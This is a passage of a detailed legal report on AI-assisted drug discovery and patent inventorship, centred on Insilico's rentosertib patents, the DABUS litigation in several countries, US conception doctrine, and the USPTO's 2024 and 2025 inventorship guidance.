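According to IPKat, describing the discovery process would arguably have strengthened the patent. When a new compound resembles older ones, the applicant has to show what is inventive about it, usually by pointing to better or unexpected properties. An account of how an AI system found an unexpected benefit could help. In IPKat's view, such an account would matter most in Europe, where the story behind an invention weighs heavily in deciding validity, and might also have supported broader claims.

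Insilico has this problem with its own work, because it published the 2020 applications in August of that year, six months before the first filing in the family that claims Compound 112. Europe generally counts an applicant's own earlier publications against a later application, so the company may have to explain there why rentosertib was not an obvious step from molecules such as C-5. Test results would probably be more persuasive than the story of designing it with AI, because European examiners mainly ask what technical problem the new molecule solves and whether a skilled person would have arrived at that molecule. The AI story could also backfire if chemists routinely use programs like Chemistry42, because a challenger could then argue that a molecule such a program readily proposes is obvious.

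IPKat also gives two reasons for a company not to describe its process in detail. The description may reveal that the company has been infringing someone else's patent, such as one on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's software for predicting protein shapes. It may also invite a challenge over inventorship, because it will help others compare what the people did with what the software did.

IPKat expects traditional drug companies to keep their methods secret for these reasons. A company like Insilico, which wants to attract drugmakers as partners, may gain more from publishing its AI success stories than it risks. Insilico left the discovery process out of the patent and published it in a journal after the patent was granted. That order kept the issue from the patent examiner, but a challenger in court can use the journal article as evidence just as easily as a passage in the patent.

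### What the USPTO expects applicants to report

The USPTO does not routinely ask applicants to state whether they used AI. An application must name the inventors, and each of them normally signs an oath or declaration that they believe they are an original inventor of the claimed invention. This fits the agency's November 2025 guidance, which Steptoe quotes as calling AI systems "instruments used by human inventors".

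The USPTO granted all four patents in the table before February 2024, when it issued its first guidance on AI and inventorship, so Insilico's applicants had no AI-specific instructions to follow for them. It granted the '493 patent later, in February 2025, while the Biden-era guidance was in force.

Regardless of the guidance, a general duty of candour requires inventors, their lawyers and anyone else substantively involved in an application to tell the USPTO about information they know to be material to patentability. If a court finds that they withheld such information to deceive the examiner, it can refuse to enforce the whole patent, including claims that the deception did not affect.

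Using AI does not by itself trigger this duty. If scientists used software to rank structures and then conceived the claimed molecule themselves, they would not have to disclose the software. But if the applicants knew that no person had conceived the molecule, they would have to tell the examiner, who would then have grounds to reject the claim.

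## Why only a human can be named as inventor

US law allows only people to be named as inventors, so Insilico could not have named its software. The courts settled this in a test case that Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, brought over an AI system called DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science". In July 2019 Thaler filed two US patent applications, one for a food container with a fractal wall and one for a light that attracts attention in an emergency. Both listed DABUS as the sole inventor.

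Thaler and his collaborators wanted to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that the systems' owners can patent those inventions. Ryan Abbott, the lawyer MIT Technology Review interviewed, argued their case. The group used a single international application to file in 18 jurisdictions, according to the campaign's website, the Artificial Inventor Project.

Thaler wrote in the space for the inventor's last name on the USPTO's forms that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He also submitted the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf and a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself. The USPTO replied that the applications were incomplete without a valid inventor and asked him to name one. He petitioned against this, but the USPTO refused because "a machine does not qualify as an inventor". A federal district court in Virginia agreed with the USPTO.

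Nobody tested Thaler's claim that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention. The USPTO chose not to dispute it, so the judges had to take it as true. The case therefore does not show that DABUS or any other AI system has invented something on its own.

### How the court read the word "individual"

Thaler appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, and lost in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Judge Leonard Stark wrote that the court only had to apply the definition in the statute, even though the question might seem to call for an inquiry into the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems.

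Since 2011, the patent statute has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention, or "the individuals collectively" if there were several. The sections on joint inventors and on inventors' sworn statements also use "individual."

The statute does not define "individual", so the court turned to *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about who can be sued under a law against torture. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the word ordinarily means a human being, and that courts should read it that way unless something indicates that Congress intended otherwise. Everyday speech and dictionaries support this reading. So does the Dictionary Act, which sets default meanings for federal laws. That Act defines "person" to include companies and other organisations "as well as individuals", which suggests that organisations are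 not themselves individuals.

The court found no sign that Congress had meant something different in patent law, and some evidence that it had not. An inventor must normally sign an oath or declaration that "such individual believes himself or herself to be the original inventor", and Congress did not add "itself". The judges declined to decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but observed that nothing in the case showed that one can, and that Thaler had made the statement himself.

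The oath supports the conclusion but is a minor part of the argument. Even if an AI system could hold beliefs, it would still not be an "individual" in the sense of *Mohamad*. The Federal Circuit had also held in earlier cases that corporations and states cannot be inventors. Its reasoning in those cases did not depend on corporations and states being groups of people, so it applied equally to a single piece of software.

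The ruling interprets a word that Congress chose and could change. It does not depend on how capable the software is, so better software would not alter the result.

### Thaler's arguments against that reading

Thaler pointed out that another section of the statute allows "whoever invents or discovers" something new to obtain a patent, and that "whoever" includes companies in the section on infringement. The court replied that obtaining a patent is still subject to the statute's other conditions, including its definition of an inventor, and that a company's ability to infringe a patent does not show that it can invent.

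Thaler also relied on section 103, under which the way an invention was made cannot negate its patentability. He argued that the USPTO violates this rule if it refuses a patent because a machine made the invention. This was probably his best textual argument, because the wording is broad. But section 103 is about obviousness, and the court held that the rule could not override a provision specifically about who may be an inventor.

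Thaler also argued on policy grounds that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, and that refusing them worked against the Constitution's aim of promoting "the progress of science and the useful arts". The judges called the policy arguments speculative. They read the constitutional clause as giving Congress a power, which it had used to pass a statute limited to human inventors. Thaler noted that South Africa had granted him a patent with DABUS as inventor, but the South African office had not been interpreting American law.

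The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 24 April 2023 (Mallesons, *DABUS dismissed again!*), which left the Federal Circuit's ruling in force. The Court declined to hear another Thaler case in 2026, but Holland & Knight (2026) explain that this was a copyright case, in which he had listed his software as the author of a work.

### What this means for the names on Insilico's patents

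The Federal Circuit left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help, saying it was "not confronted today" with that question. Thaler's case was simple because he denied any part in the conception. Insilico's position differs because its scientists did take part in the design.

The ruling fully explains why no patent on rentosertib names Chemistry42 as an inventor, since the USPTO would have treated an application that did so as defective. Insilico would have had to leave the software off whether it had contributed a little or nearly everything, so its absence doesn't show how much it contributed.

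But the ruling only determines who is eligible to be an inventor, so it does not show that the five named people are the right ones. Steptoe makes a similar distinction, writing that Insilico's patents comply with the human-only rule "on their face". The firm suggests that Insilico could answer a challenger by saying that it followed *Thaler* exactly and named every human who took part in conception. That would be a good answer if at least one person conceived each claimed invention, but following *Thaler* would not help if nobody did.

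Thaler and the USPTO agreed about the facts and disputed only whether the legal definition of "inventor" could include an AI. A lawsuit between Insilico and a generic manufacturer over rentosertib would be about what each person did, since both sides would accept that an inventor must be human.

### The same rule in other countries

Thaler has tested the human-only rule in several of the places where Insilico has applied for patents on rentosertib. He lost in nearly all of them, though not always for the same reasons.

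British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that this must be a natural person. Thaler's fallback argument was that he owned whatever his AI system, DABUS, produced, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, answered that this rule applies to physical property and not to ideas for new devices. He added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. That is much closer to how Insilico presents its own work.

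In Australia, a single judge at first ruled for Thaler, according to Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, a repost of an IPKat article. The Full Federal Court overturned the decision in April 2022. Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* reported that the country's highest court then ended the case. South Korean and New Zealand courts have also rejected DABUS as an inventor.

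Japan's ruling has the widest consequences. Its patent office rejected the application because Thaler ignored an instruction to name a natural person. Yabe (2025), in *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, describes this as a dispute about a formality that the Intellectual Property High Court used to consider who can be an inventor under Japanese law. In January 2025, the court held that only inventions made by a natural person qualify for a patent. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation that follows software law. So an invention that no person made should not qualify for a patent in Japan, even if the application names a person as inventor.

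In *T 0528/25*, decided on 5 February 2026, the Boards of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, because the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor and a machine cannot hold rights. But they said that European law does not exclude AI-generated inventions from protection. In their view, developing an invention with AI always takes some human input, so it should be possible to find a contributor who can be named as inventor.

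South Africa is the exception, because it granted the DABUS patent. But its patent office checks only basic formalities, as Grünecker's *Only human beings can be inventors* explains, and no official there decided whether a machine can invent.

### What patent offices check

Patent offices that require a human inventor mostly do not check whether the right person is named. The British office accepts any genuine and plausible statement of who the inventor was. Under its rules, the EPO does not verify that the designation is accurate, and the German office has no general duty to check it either. The USPTO relies on the inventors' sworn statements.

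Thaler's next filing showed how little these patent offices investigate. On 22 December 2023, two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, he filed a new British form naming himself as the inventor. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention independently and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The office refused the form. The High Court of England and Wales upheld the refusal in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), because Thaler's own attachment made the form "obviously defective".

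Thaler complained that the office was treating him worse for being open about the AI. The judge accepted that an applicant who named himself and didn't mention the AI would have met no objection. The office's barrister had told the Supreme Court the same thing, saying that officials do not ask whether the named person was really the inventor and do not even "check the electoral roll". The judge said a duty to identify AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but was not a matter for him. In November 2025 the High Court of England and Wales refused Thaler permission to appeal, leaving him to ask the Court of Appeal directly.

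The EPO case of February 2026 was very similar. Thaler again named himself and attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention, and the board found the documents contradictory. He eventually offered a form naming only himself, but the board refused to consider it because it came too late. The examiners had twice invited him to file another request, and he had declined.

These rulings give applicants a reason not to mention AI's role in an invention. Insilico's patents name people as inventors and do not discuss the software, so a patent office has nothing in them that would lead it to question who the inventors are. The grant of a patent is therefore weak evidence that its list of inventors is correct.

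### How much human involvement Europe and China require

German judges have been more willing to accept Thaler as an inventor. In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice refused to accept the machine as an inventor but allowed a form naming Thaler as the inventor who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court treated the words about prompting DABUS as describing a tool he had used. It held that a person who makes "a human contribution that has significantly influenced the overall success" can be the inventor, even if the AI system contributed more.

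The court did not decide what kind of contribution is enough, but it mentioned several possibilities, including owning the system, training it on particular data, starting the search that produced the invention, and choosing among the results. Insilico's team did at least the last two for rentosertib, so somebody at the company very likely meets the German standard, though this doesn't establish that all five named people do.

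The judges also relied on a factual claim from legal literature published between 2019 and 2023, that no existing system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. That claim will become a weaker basis for naming a person as inventor as software needs less direction, because the "influence" could amount to no more than typing a single request.

According to the EPO Boards of Appeal, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court went a little further in June 2025. It accepted Thaler as the inventor because he had helped to provide data and train DABUS, and had then recognised its output as an invention. The EPO board described recognising what is new and important in the output as "the core work of an inventor", but declined to say how much human contribution European law requires. Both views favour Insilico, whose scientists selected and tested compounds. But the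 German and Swiss decisions concerned what an applicant may write on a form, so they do not guarantee that a named inventor would win a later dispute with someone who claimed to be the real inventor.

In China, where Insilico is running its Phase III trial, the rules became stricter on 1 January 2026. The Chinese patent office already barred applicants from naming AI systems as inventors. The revised guidelines, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025), specify that an inventor must be a natural person and require truthful identity information for every inventor listed. DLA Piper (2025) explains that AI is excluded because only those whom civil law recognises as able to hold rights can have an inventor's rights.

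China defines an inventor as somebody who made "a creative contribution to the substantive features of an invention", and its guidelines forbid applicants to list false inventors. Examiners generally do not check this unless evidence suggests a problem. Insilico has publicly credited its software with the discovery, so an examiner could treat a press release as a reason to ask questions. Insilico could answer with the scientific paper, which records what its people chose.

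The Chinese patent office rejected the DABUS application and upheld its decision on re-examination. Thaler has challenged this in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. The case was still pending when ip fray published *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*, which predicts that future litigation will test how much a person must contribute.

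## Conception, the test of who counts as an inventor

Under US law, an inventor must be human and must have conceived the invention, alone or with others. The patent statute does not define conception, so judges use a definition from an 1890 treatise. Conception is the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". In the leading case, *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), Judge Mayer of the Federal Circuit explained that the idea must cover every feature of the claim and that the inventor must have settled on a particular solution. Conception is complete when someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry out the idea without extensive research or experimentation.

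Wanting a drug that blocks a certain enzyme, or having a research plan for finding one, is not enough for conception, because the drug itself still has to be found.

Carrying out somebody else's idea doesn't make a person an inventor either, because conception is already complete. A chemist who makes a new molecule to a colleague's design helps with reduction to practice, the step of making the invention and showing that it works. The chemist's work may require years of training, but if it takes only the ordinary skill of the field, the colleague is the sole inventor. An inventor can also do without laboratory work, since filing a patent application legally counts as reduction to practice.

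### How the court applied the test to AZT

*Burroughs Wellcome* was about AZT, a drug for HIV. The company had six patents on preparations of AZT and ways of using it, all naming the same five employees as inventors. In October 1984 one of them, Janet Rideout, picked AZT and several other compounds for testing against two mouse viruses of the same general type as HIV. AZT worked well at low concentrations.

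Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a test that used live HIV and human cells. On 4 February 1985 the company sent them a sample of AZT, labelled only "Compound S". By 6 February the company had drafted a patent application that described AZT's structure, the doses and how to treat patients. Two weeks later Samuel Broder of the NIH phoned to say the compound was active against HIV.

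When the generic manufacturers Barr and Novopharm wanted to sell AZT, they argued that Broder and his NIH colleagues were joint inventors. Barr had obtained a licence from the US government, which would have owned the NIH scientists' share of the patents. The manufacturers said that Burroughs Wellcome's scientists could only hope AZT would work against HIV until the NIH results came in, because tests on mouse viruses were a poor guide to HIV.

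The court rejected this argument for five of the six patents. Judge Mayer wrote that "an inventor need not know that his invention will work". By the time the company's scientists finished the draft, they had a particular drug and use in mind, in enough detail for others to follow. Their level of confidence and their reasons for choosing AZT did not matter. The NIH scientists had used considerable skill, and very few others could have interpreted the results, but their tests confirmed an invention that the company's scientists had already made.

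The sixth patent claimed a method of using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. An NIH study in patients showed this effect months after the draft. Broder testified that nobody had known beforehand whether T-cells could recover, since an earlier drug had acted against the virus without restoring them. The court sent the case back for trial on whether the named inventors had actually thought of the rise in T-cells, and it did not matter whether a skilled person could have predicted it.

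Judge Alan Lourie dissented on this point, arguing that treating HIV with AZT inevitably raises the T-cell count, so the sixth patent covered the same invention as the others. He compared the majority's reasoning to saying that giving someone aspirin for pain is one invention and triggering its pain-relieving mechanism is another. His objection has some force, but the majority's approach follows from judging each claim separately. The same people can be the inventors of one claim but not of a closely related one.

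The draft application was important as evidence. Conception happens in the mind, so courts require corroboration of an inventor's account, preferably a document from the time. Such evidence may be harder to find when people work with AI. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that the records of such projects can show plenty of human activity without establishing which person conceived the claimed invention.

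### New molecules, and inventions that begin with an experiment

AZT was a known compound, and chemists already knew how to make it. Conception of a new molecule is harder to establish, because an inventor must know its specific structure and a working method of making it.

The Federal Circuit applied this rule in *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) and *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), two disputes over the DNA that codes for a human protein. The people claiming to have conceived the DNA knew what it did but not its sequence. The court held that conception did not occur until experiments revealed the sequence. By the same reasoning, a scientist can list every property a new drug should have and still not have conceived the drug.

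Conception therefore sometimes comes only when an experiment succeeds, which lawyers call simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), a scientist hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of the size specified in the claim. The court found that this hope was not a conception because the scientist had no reasonable expectation of getting that size.

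Barr and Novopharm wanted this doctrine to cover any field where results are hard to predict, which would include most drug research. Mayer refused because the test is how settled the particular inventor's idea was. If later failures force the inventor to keep changing the idea, it was not yet definite and permanent. Lourie disagreed with this too, saying that a later failure cannot undo an earlier conception.

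The dispute over who first invented CRISPR gene editing in animal and plant cells shows how hard it is to decide when an invention has been conceived. In 2022 the USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board ruled for the Broad Institute against the University of California, the University of Vienna and the scientist Emmanuelle Charpentier. The Federal Circuit vacated the ruling on conception in May 2025 because the board had required Broad's opponents to show that they knew their system would work, according to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Vacates CRISPR Ruling for Broad Institute Due to PTAB Error* (2025). The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the board had focused on the scientists' experimental difficulties and had not properly considered what routine methods could achieve.

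In March 2026 the board reached the same result under the corrected standard. It found that the scientists had no definite and permanent idea on the dates they claimed because, in the words of Knobbe Martens' *One Battle After Another*, they "continued to make substantive modifications". Such contests are disappearing because the US adopted a system in 2013 that gives priority to whoever files first. But the USPTO treats the old cases as a guide to what conception means in deciding who the inventor is.

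Someone must also recognise the invention. A chemist who makes a new compound by accident and throws it away has not conceived it. When several people invent something together, only one of them needs to recognise it.

### Joint inventors and the Pannu factors

Most drugs come from teams, so courts need a way to separate joint inventors from people who merely helped. Under *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), each joint inventor must meet three conditions, known as the Pannu factors:

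- They contributed in some significant way to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention.
- Their contribution was "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention.
- They did more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the field to the real inventors.

The USPTO reads the words "or reduction to practice" in the first condition as referring to inventions that nobody can conceive until an experiment succeeds, so the condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

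Joint inventors do not have to contribute equally or work in the same place or at the same time, and they can contribute well before anyone has the final idea. In *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), two scientists counted as joint inventors of a cancer treatment that uses antibodies against the protein PD-1. They had found that human tumours carry a partner protein, PD-L1, and that the interaction between the two proteins holds back the immune response, but they had not thought of the treatment itself.

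Courts judge inventorship claim by claim, so every claim needs at least one inventor. If a team conceived nine claims but nobody conceived the tenth, the nine do not make up for it.

### The USPTO's guidance of February 2024

None of these cases involved software that proposes the invention. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the USPTO to address the subject, which it did in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). That guidance is no longer in force. In it, the USPTO accepted that an AI system could "perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship", but said that people who used one could still be inventors if they had contributed significantly to the invention.

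The USPTO used the Pannu factors to decide whether a person's contribution was significant. It acknowledged that these factors generally apply to two or more people, but reasoned that one person working with an AI system should also have to meet them. Each claim needed a significant contribution from at least one person, and the applicant had to cancel or amend any claim that lacked one.

The USPTO offered five principles for applying this test:

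1. Using an AI system does not stop a person from being an inventor if they contributed significantly.
2. Recognising a problem and putting it to an AI system is not enough, but constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be.
3. Recognising that the output is valuable is not necessarily enough, and neither is reducing it to practice. Someone who makes a significant contribution to the output may be an inventor, and so, in certain situations, may someone who runs a successful experiment with it.
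4. Designing, building or training an AI system to solve a specific problem can be a significant contribution to what the system then produces.
5. Owning or overseeing an AI system does not make someone an inventor.

Commentators had disagreed about whether AI could contribute this much. The American Intellectual Property Law Association told the USPTO that people still made the core inventive decisions. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, thought AI was becoming creative enough to make patentable contributions while the person only directed it to a problem. The USPTO did not settle the disagreement, but it told examiners to reject a claim if the application or outside evidence indicated that no named person had contributed significantly to it.

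### The drug example

*Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, one of the worked examples the USPTO published with the 2024 guidance, is about an imaginary university team looking for a prostate cancer drug. Marisa, a professor, wants a molecule that binds to a mutated form of the androgen receptor, a protein that drives some prostate cancers, without binding much to the normal form. Naz is her postdoctoral fellow, and Raghu is the university's AI expert. Lauren, a data scientist, trained and maintains a program that predicts how strongly a compound will bind to a protein.

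Marisa suggests a public dataset of about 20,000 compounds. Raghu runs them through Lauren's program, which gives each a score between 0 and 1, and sorts the results. Marisa picks the top six for the laboratory. The example then continues in two ways.

In the first scenario, Naz makes all six and finds that the best, CID_1, binds to the normal receptor as well as the mutated one, which would cause side effects. Marisa and Naz work out from the receptor's shape that changing the molecule could help. They try several changes and get a better version, CID_1-mod. The university claims both the method (claim 1) and the new molecule (claim 2).

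The USPTO concluded that Marisa and Naz were the inventors of both claims. The software had picked a starting point, but they found what was wrong with it, decided how to change it and made the new molecule. Raghu was not an inventor, although claim 1 includes the step he carried out. He had formatted data that Marisa suggested in the only way the program accepts and sorted a list. This work took ordinary skill and was minor compared with the rest of the invention. Lauren was not an inventor either, because she had trained the program for general use, not for Marisa's problem.

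In the second scenario, the software designs the molecule. Raghu builds a new generative program, Molecule Optimizer, which takes a compound and returns an improved one that nobody has made before. Marisa chooses five properties that affect how the body handles a drug and whether it is toxic. She sets the best range for each and combines them into a single score for the program to maximise. She also makes and tests some of the early outputs, and Raghu uses the results to fine-tune the program. Given the original six compounds, the program returns six modified ones. Marisa makes these and finds MID_1 the most promising. Naz has no part in this scenario.

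Here the USPTO named Raghu and Marisa, but again not Lauren, as the inventors of MID_1 (claim 3). They had built the program for this specific problem, so the USPTO applied its fourth principle and treated the program as an essential building block of the molecule. Marisa had also recognised that MID_1 could work as a drug, which in the USPTO's view completed the conception.

Claim 3 is the difficult one because neither Raghu nor Marisa worked out the structure of MID_1. The USPTO counted their work on the program as a contribution to the conception of the molecule. *Dana-Farber* gives this some support, but in that case people also took the final step.

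### The guidance of November 2025

On 28 November 2025, under President Trump, the USPTO rescinded its earlier guidance "in its entirety". The replacement, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), takes up two pages of the Federal Register, compared with nine for the earlier version, and contains no worked examples.

The main change is that the USPTO now applies the Pannu factors only when two or more people may be joint inventors. If one person worked with an AI system, joint inventorship does not arise, because software is not a person. The only issue is whether that person conceived the invention, under the same standard that applies to any other invention. If several people worked with an AI system, the factors apply among them, and the use of software does not change the analysis.

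The USPTO reasons that AI systems are instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment, software or research databases. It relies on old cases about inventors who had help. In 1853 the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether Samuel Morse got his information from books or from conversations with experts. The USPTO extends this to AI systems, saying they "may provide services and generate ideas, but they remain tools".

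Under *Burroughs Wellcome*, a person must have had every limitation of the claimed invention in mind, clearly enough that only ordinary skill was needed to carry it out. They must also be able to describe it with particularity, since otherwise they cannot later prove that they had a complete mental picture of it.

### The drug example under the new guidance

The result in the first scenario is probably the same. Marisa and Naz worked out the changes to CID_1, so they knew the structure of the new molecule and how to make it. Several people were involved, so the Pannu factors still apply and still exclude Raghu and Lauren.

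The second scenario is much less certain. Before the program ran, Raghu and Marisa knew which properties they wanted but not the structure of MID_1. Under *Amgen*, knowing only the properties does not count as conceiving the molecule. After the program ran, Marisa knew the structure, made the molecule and saw that it was promising. Whether she conceived it depends on whether a person can conceive a structure by reading it in a program's output.

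She has a good argument under the USPTO's text, which describes the question as whether a person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention". She had that knowledge by the time of filing. The idea came from the program, but the USPTO says tools may supply ideas.

The argument against Marisa relies on the older definition of conception, which requires the idea to form in the inventor's mind. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), which the USPTO cited in 2024, the Federal Circuit held that taking an invention from someone else and appreciating it was not conception. If Raghu had drawn MID_1 by hand and passed it to Marisa, he would have been the inventor. It is hard to see why she should be the inventor if a program drew it instead. She could reply that the rule in *Solvay* prevents people from claiming what another inventor conceived, and that there is no other inventor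 here.

Raghu's position is weaker than it was in 2024 because the USPTO has withdrawn the principle that made him an inventor for building the program. He could still rely on *Dana-Farber*, which remains good law, but he would have to show that his work contributed to the conception of MID_1, not just to the program that produced it.

The two versions differ most clearly when Marisa works alone with a generative program she bought. In 2024 she would have had to show a significant contribution, such as a carefully constructed prompt or, in some situations, a successful experiment. Typing in a problem and recognising a good answer might not have been enough. Under the 2025 text she has to show only that she conceived the molecule. She can do that easily if knowing the structure counts as conception, but she can't if she had to think of it herself.

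| Claim | Inventors in 2024 | Likely result under the 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: the method of finding and making the drug | Marisa and Naz | The same |
| Claim 2: CID_1-mod, which the scientists designed from the software's pick | Marisa and Naz | The same |
| Claim 3: MID_1, which the software designed | Raghu and Marisa, who built the program for this problem | Uncertain: Marisa if knowing the structure is enough, and possibly nobody if it is not |
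| Variation: Marisa alone, with a ready-made program that designs the molecule | Marisa, if she could show a significant contribution | Uncertain for the same reason, with no Pannu factors to apply |

### Whether the new version avoids the question

Lawyers interpret the 2025 guidance differently. One law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*, says that selecting or interpreting AI results, or writing insightful prompts, may now be enough to make someone an inventor. Sterne Kessler's *Intellectual Property Challenges in AI-Driven Drug Discovery* is less optimistic. It says conception remains a problem for drug discovery if it requires a specific solution that takes only ordinary skill to carry out, and asks whether a person's choice of which compound to develop is really the inventive contribution. Bloomberg Law's *How Do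 You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* finds the guidance straightforward for a single inventor using AI as a tool, but says it doesn't consider differences between AI models.

Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the blog Patent Docs, offer the best explanation of the change. Both versions interpret the same Federal Circuit cases, and no new ruling prompted the second. The administration changed, and the new one wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. Rich and Borella compare the change to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where officials enforce the same rules differently.

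The new version has some merit. The Pannu factors compare a person's contribution with those of the other inventors, so they make little sense when there are no other inventors. The USPTO itself inferred that they extend to one person and a program. A single standard for all inventions is also simpler, and it is the one courts use.

But the USPTO has made it less likely that anyone will ask, before a patent issues, who conceived the invention. Its 2024 and 2025 guidance both presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors. In 2024 the USPTO told examiners to check this carefully against the evidence and to reject claims that lacked a significant human contribution. In 2025 it dropped that instruction and told examiners to reject an application only if it lists an AI system or other non-human as an inventor. Renner Otto's *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance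 on AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to look for human conception themselves, "even if the USPTO will not".

Calling AI a tool does not solve the problem either, because a tool such as a microscope or a database can help someone reach an idea but does not normally give its user the complete structure of a new molecule. The 2025 text requires a human to have conceived the invention and allows software to generate ideas, but it does not explain what happens when the generated idea is the whole invention.

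Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expects applicants to "lie about who made AI-generated inventions". He predicts the USPTO will let them, and that the patents will be in trouble when their owners try to enforce them in court, according to ETCentric's *Patent Office Updates Guidelines for Inventions Created by AI*. Some applicants may not be lying, since someone who has read and tested a structure could honestly believe they conceived it.

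### Why the courts will decide

Courts do not have to follow either version of the guidance. In 2024 the USPTO stated that its guidance did not have "the force and effect of law". Examiners follow the guidance when handling applications, but a judge deciding whether a patent is valid applies the statute and earlier cases. Withdrawing the 2024 version did not remove the precedents it relied on, so a patent that passed easily under the 2025 approach could still fail in court.

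As of mid-November 2026, judges had not addressed the 2025 approach, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese outlet summarising an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody. The closest recent ruling, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (April 2026), does not involve AI. The Federal Circuit struck down a fencing company's patents because they omitted an inventor and the company could not correct the error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026). Judge Lourie, who dissented in part in *Burroughs Wellcome*, wrote the opinion.

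Another law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance*, expects future cases to depend partly on what "mental picture" the inventors can prove they had at the time. It recommends that inventors record how they trained the system, what prompts they used and what they did with the results. Nixon Peabody's alert suggests that if a prompt supplied the genetic data of particular cancer patients and asked for genes meeting set criteria, a court might treat it as evidence that the software was following a person's instructions. If the prompt only asked for every possible therapy in the data, the patent owner would need evidence that somebody did creative screening or testing afterwards.

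## Whether the named people conceived the molecule, and what follows if they did not

As Steptoe notes, no court or agency has yet said how much of a molecule's conception has to happen in a person's mind. A generic manufacturer that wanted to sell its own rentosertib could force a court to decide, with an argument like this:

1. A valid patent names the people who conceived what it claims, and every claim needs at least one such person.
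2. Conceiving a new compound means having its structure in mind, along with a way of making it.
3. Software produced rentosertib's structure before anyone at Insilico had it in mind.
4. Reading a structure that software has produced is not the same as conceiving it.

If all four statements are true, nobody conceived rentosertib and a claim to it is invalid. Steptoe outlines a shorter argument, that AI conceived the molecule and therefore the people named on the patent did not. The fourth statement must be stated explicitly because a scientist who first saw the structure on a screen might still have conceived it at that moment.

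### What the law requires

The safest part of the argument is that every claim needs a human inventor, since the statute and *Thaler* both require one. It is less clear how much of the invention must come from people. When two chemists invent a drug together, their contributions add up to the complete idea. When a chemist works with a program, the chemist may contribute an important part while the rest comes from the program. *Thaler* did not decide whether an invention made that way can be patented.

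The patent is probably not defective for failing to name the software as a joint inventor. The statute defines joint inventors as individuals, so a list of all the human inventors omits nobody whom the law recognises. If the software did count as a joint inventor, as a challenger could argue, omitting it would make the patent defective even if people had contributed a great deal.

Under *Oka v. Youssefyeh*, a 1988 Federal Circuit case that Bloomberg Law discusses, conceiving a compound requires both the idea of its structure and possession of a working method of making it. Insilico could emphasise the method, because Chemistry42 estimates how easy a molecule would be to make, but chemists had to make it. The lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law think a chemist would probably be a joint inventor if a team could make an AI-generated compound only with that chemist's help.

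That argument works only if the synthesis took more than ordinary skill, and Insilico's general counsel, Wang, has made it harder to use. She writes that in AI drug discovery synthesis is "often a standard follow-up step rather than a significant intellectual contribution". She adds that contract laboratories frequently do it and that programs can now work out synthesis routes. She was trying to persuade the USPTO not to credit the wrong people, but a challenger could quote her against any inventor whose main contribution was making the compound.

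### Whether the software came first

The published record supports this for the early molecules but not for rentosertib. The *Nature Biotechnology* paper does not identify who or what proposed the structure that came out of lead optimisation. Steptoe's summary goes straight from the 30 generative models to rentosertib as the best of "what came back", which makes the software's role look clearer than it is.

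If a chemist studied a faulty early molecule and drew the change that led to rentosertib, the argument against the patent claim to rentosertib fails. If Chemistry42 proposed the change, the challenger is right about the order of events. Insilico's files may contain dated output from the program and dated notes by the chemists, which would show whether the program or a chemist proposed the change first. Either side could rely on these records.

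### Whether a person can conceive a structure by reading it

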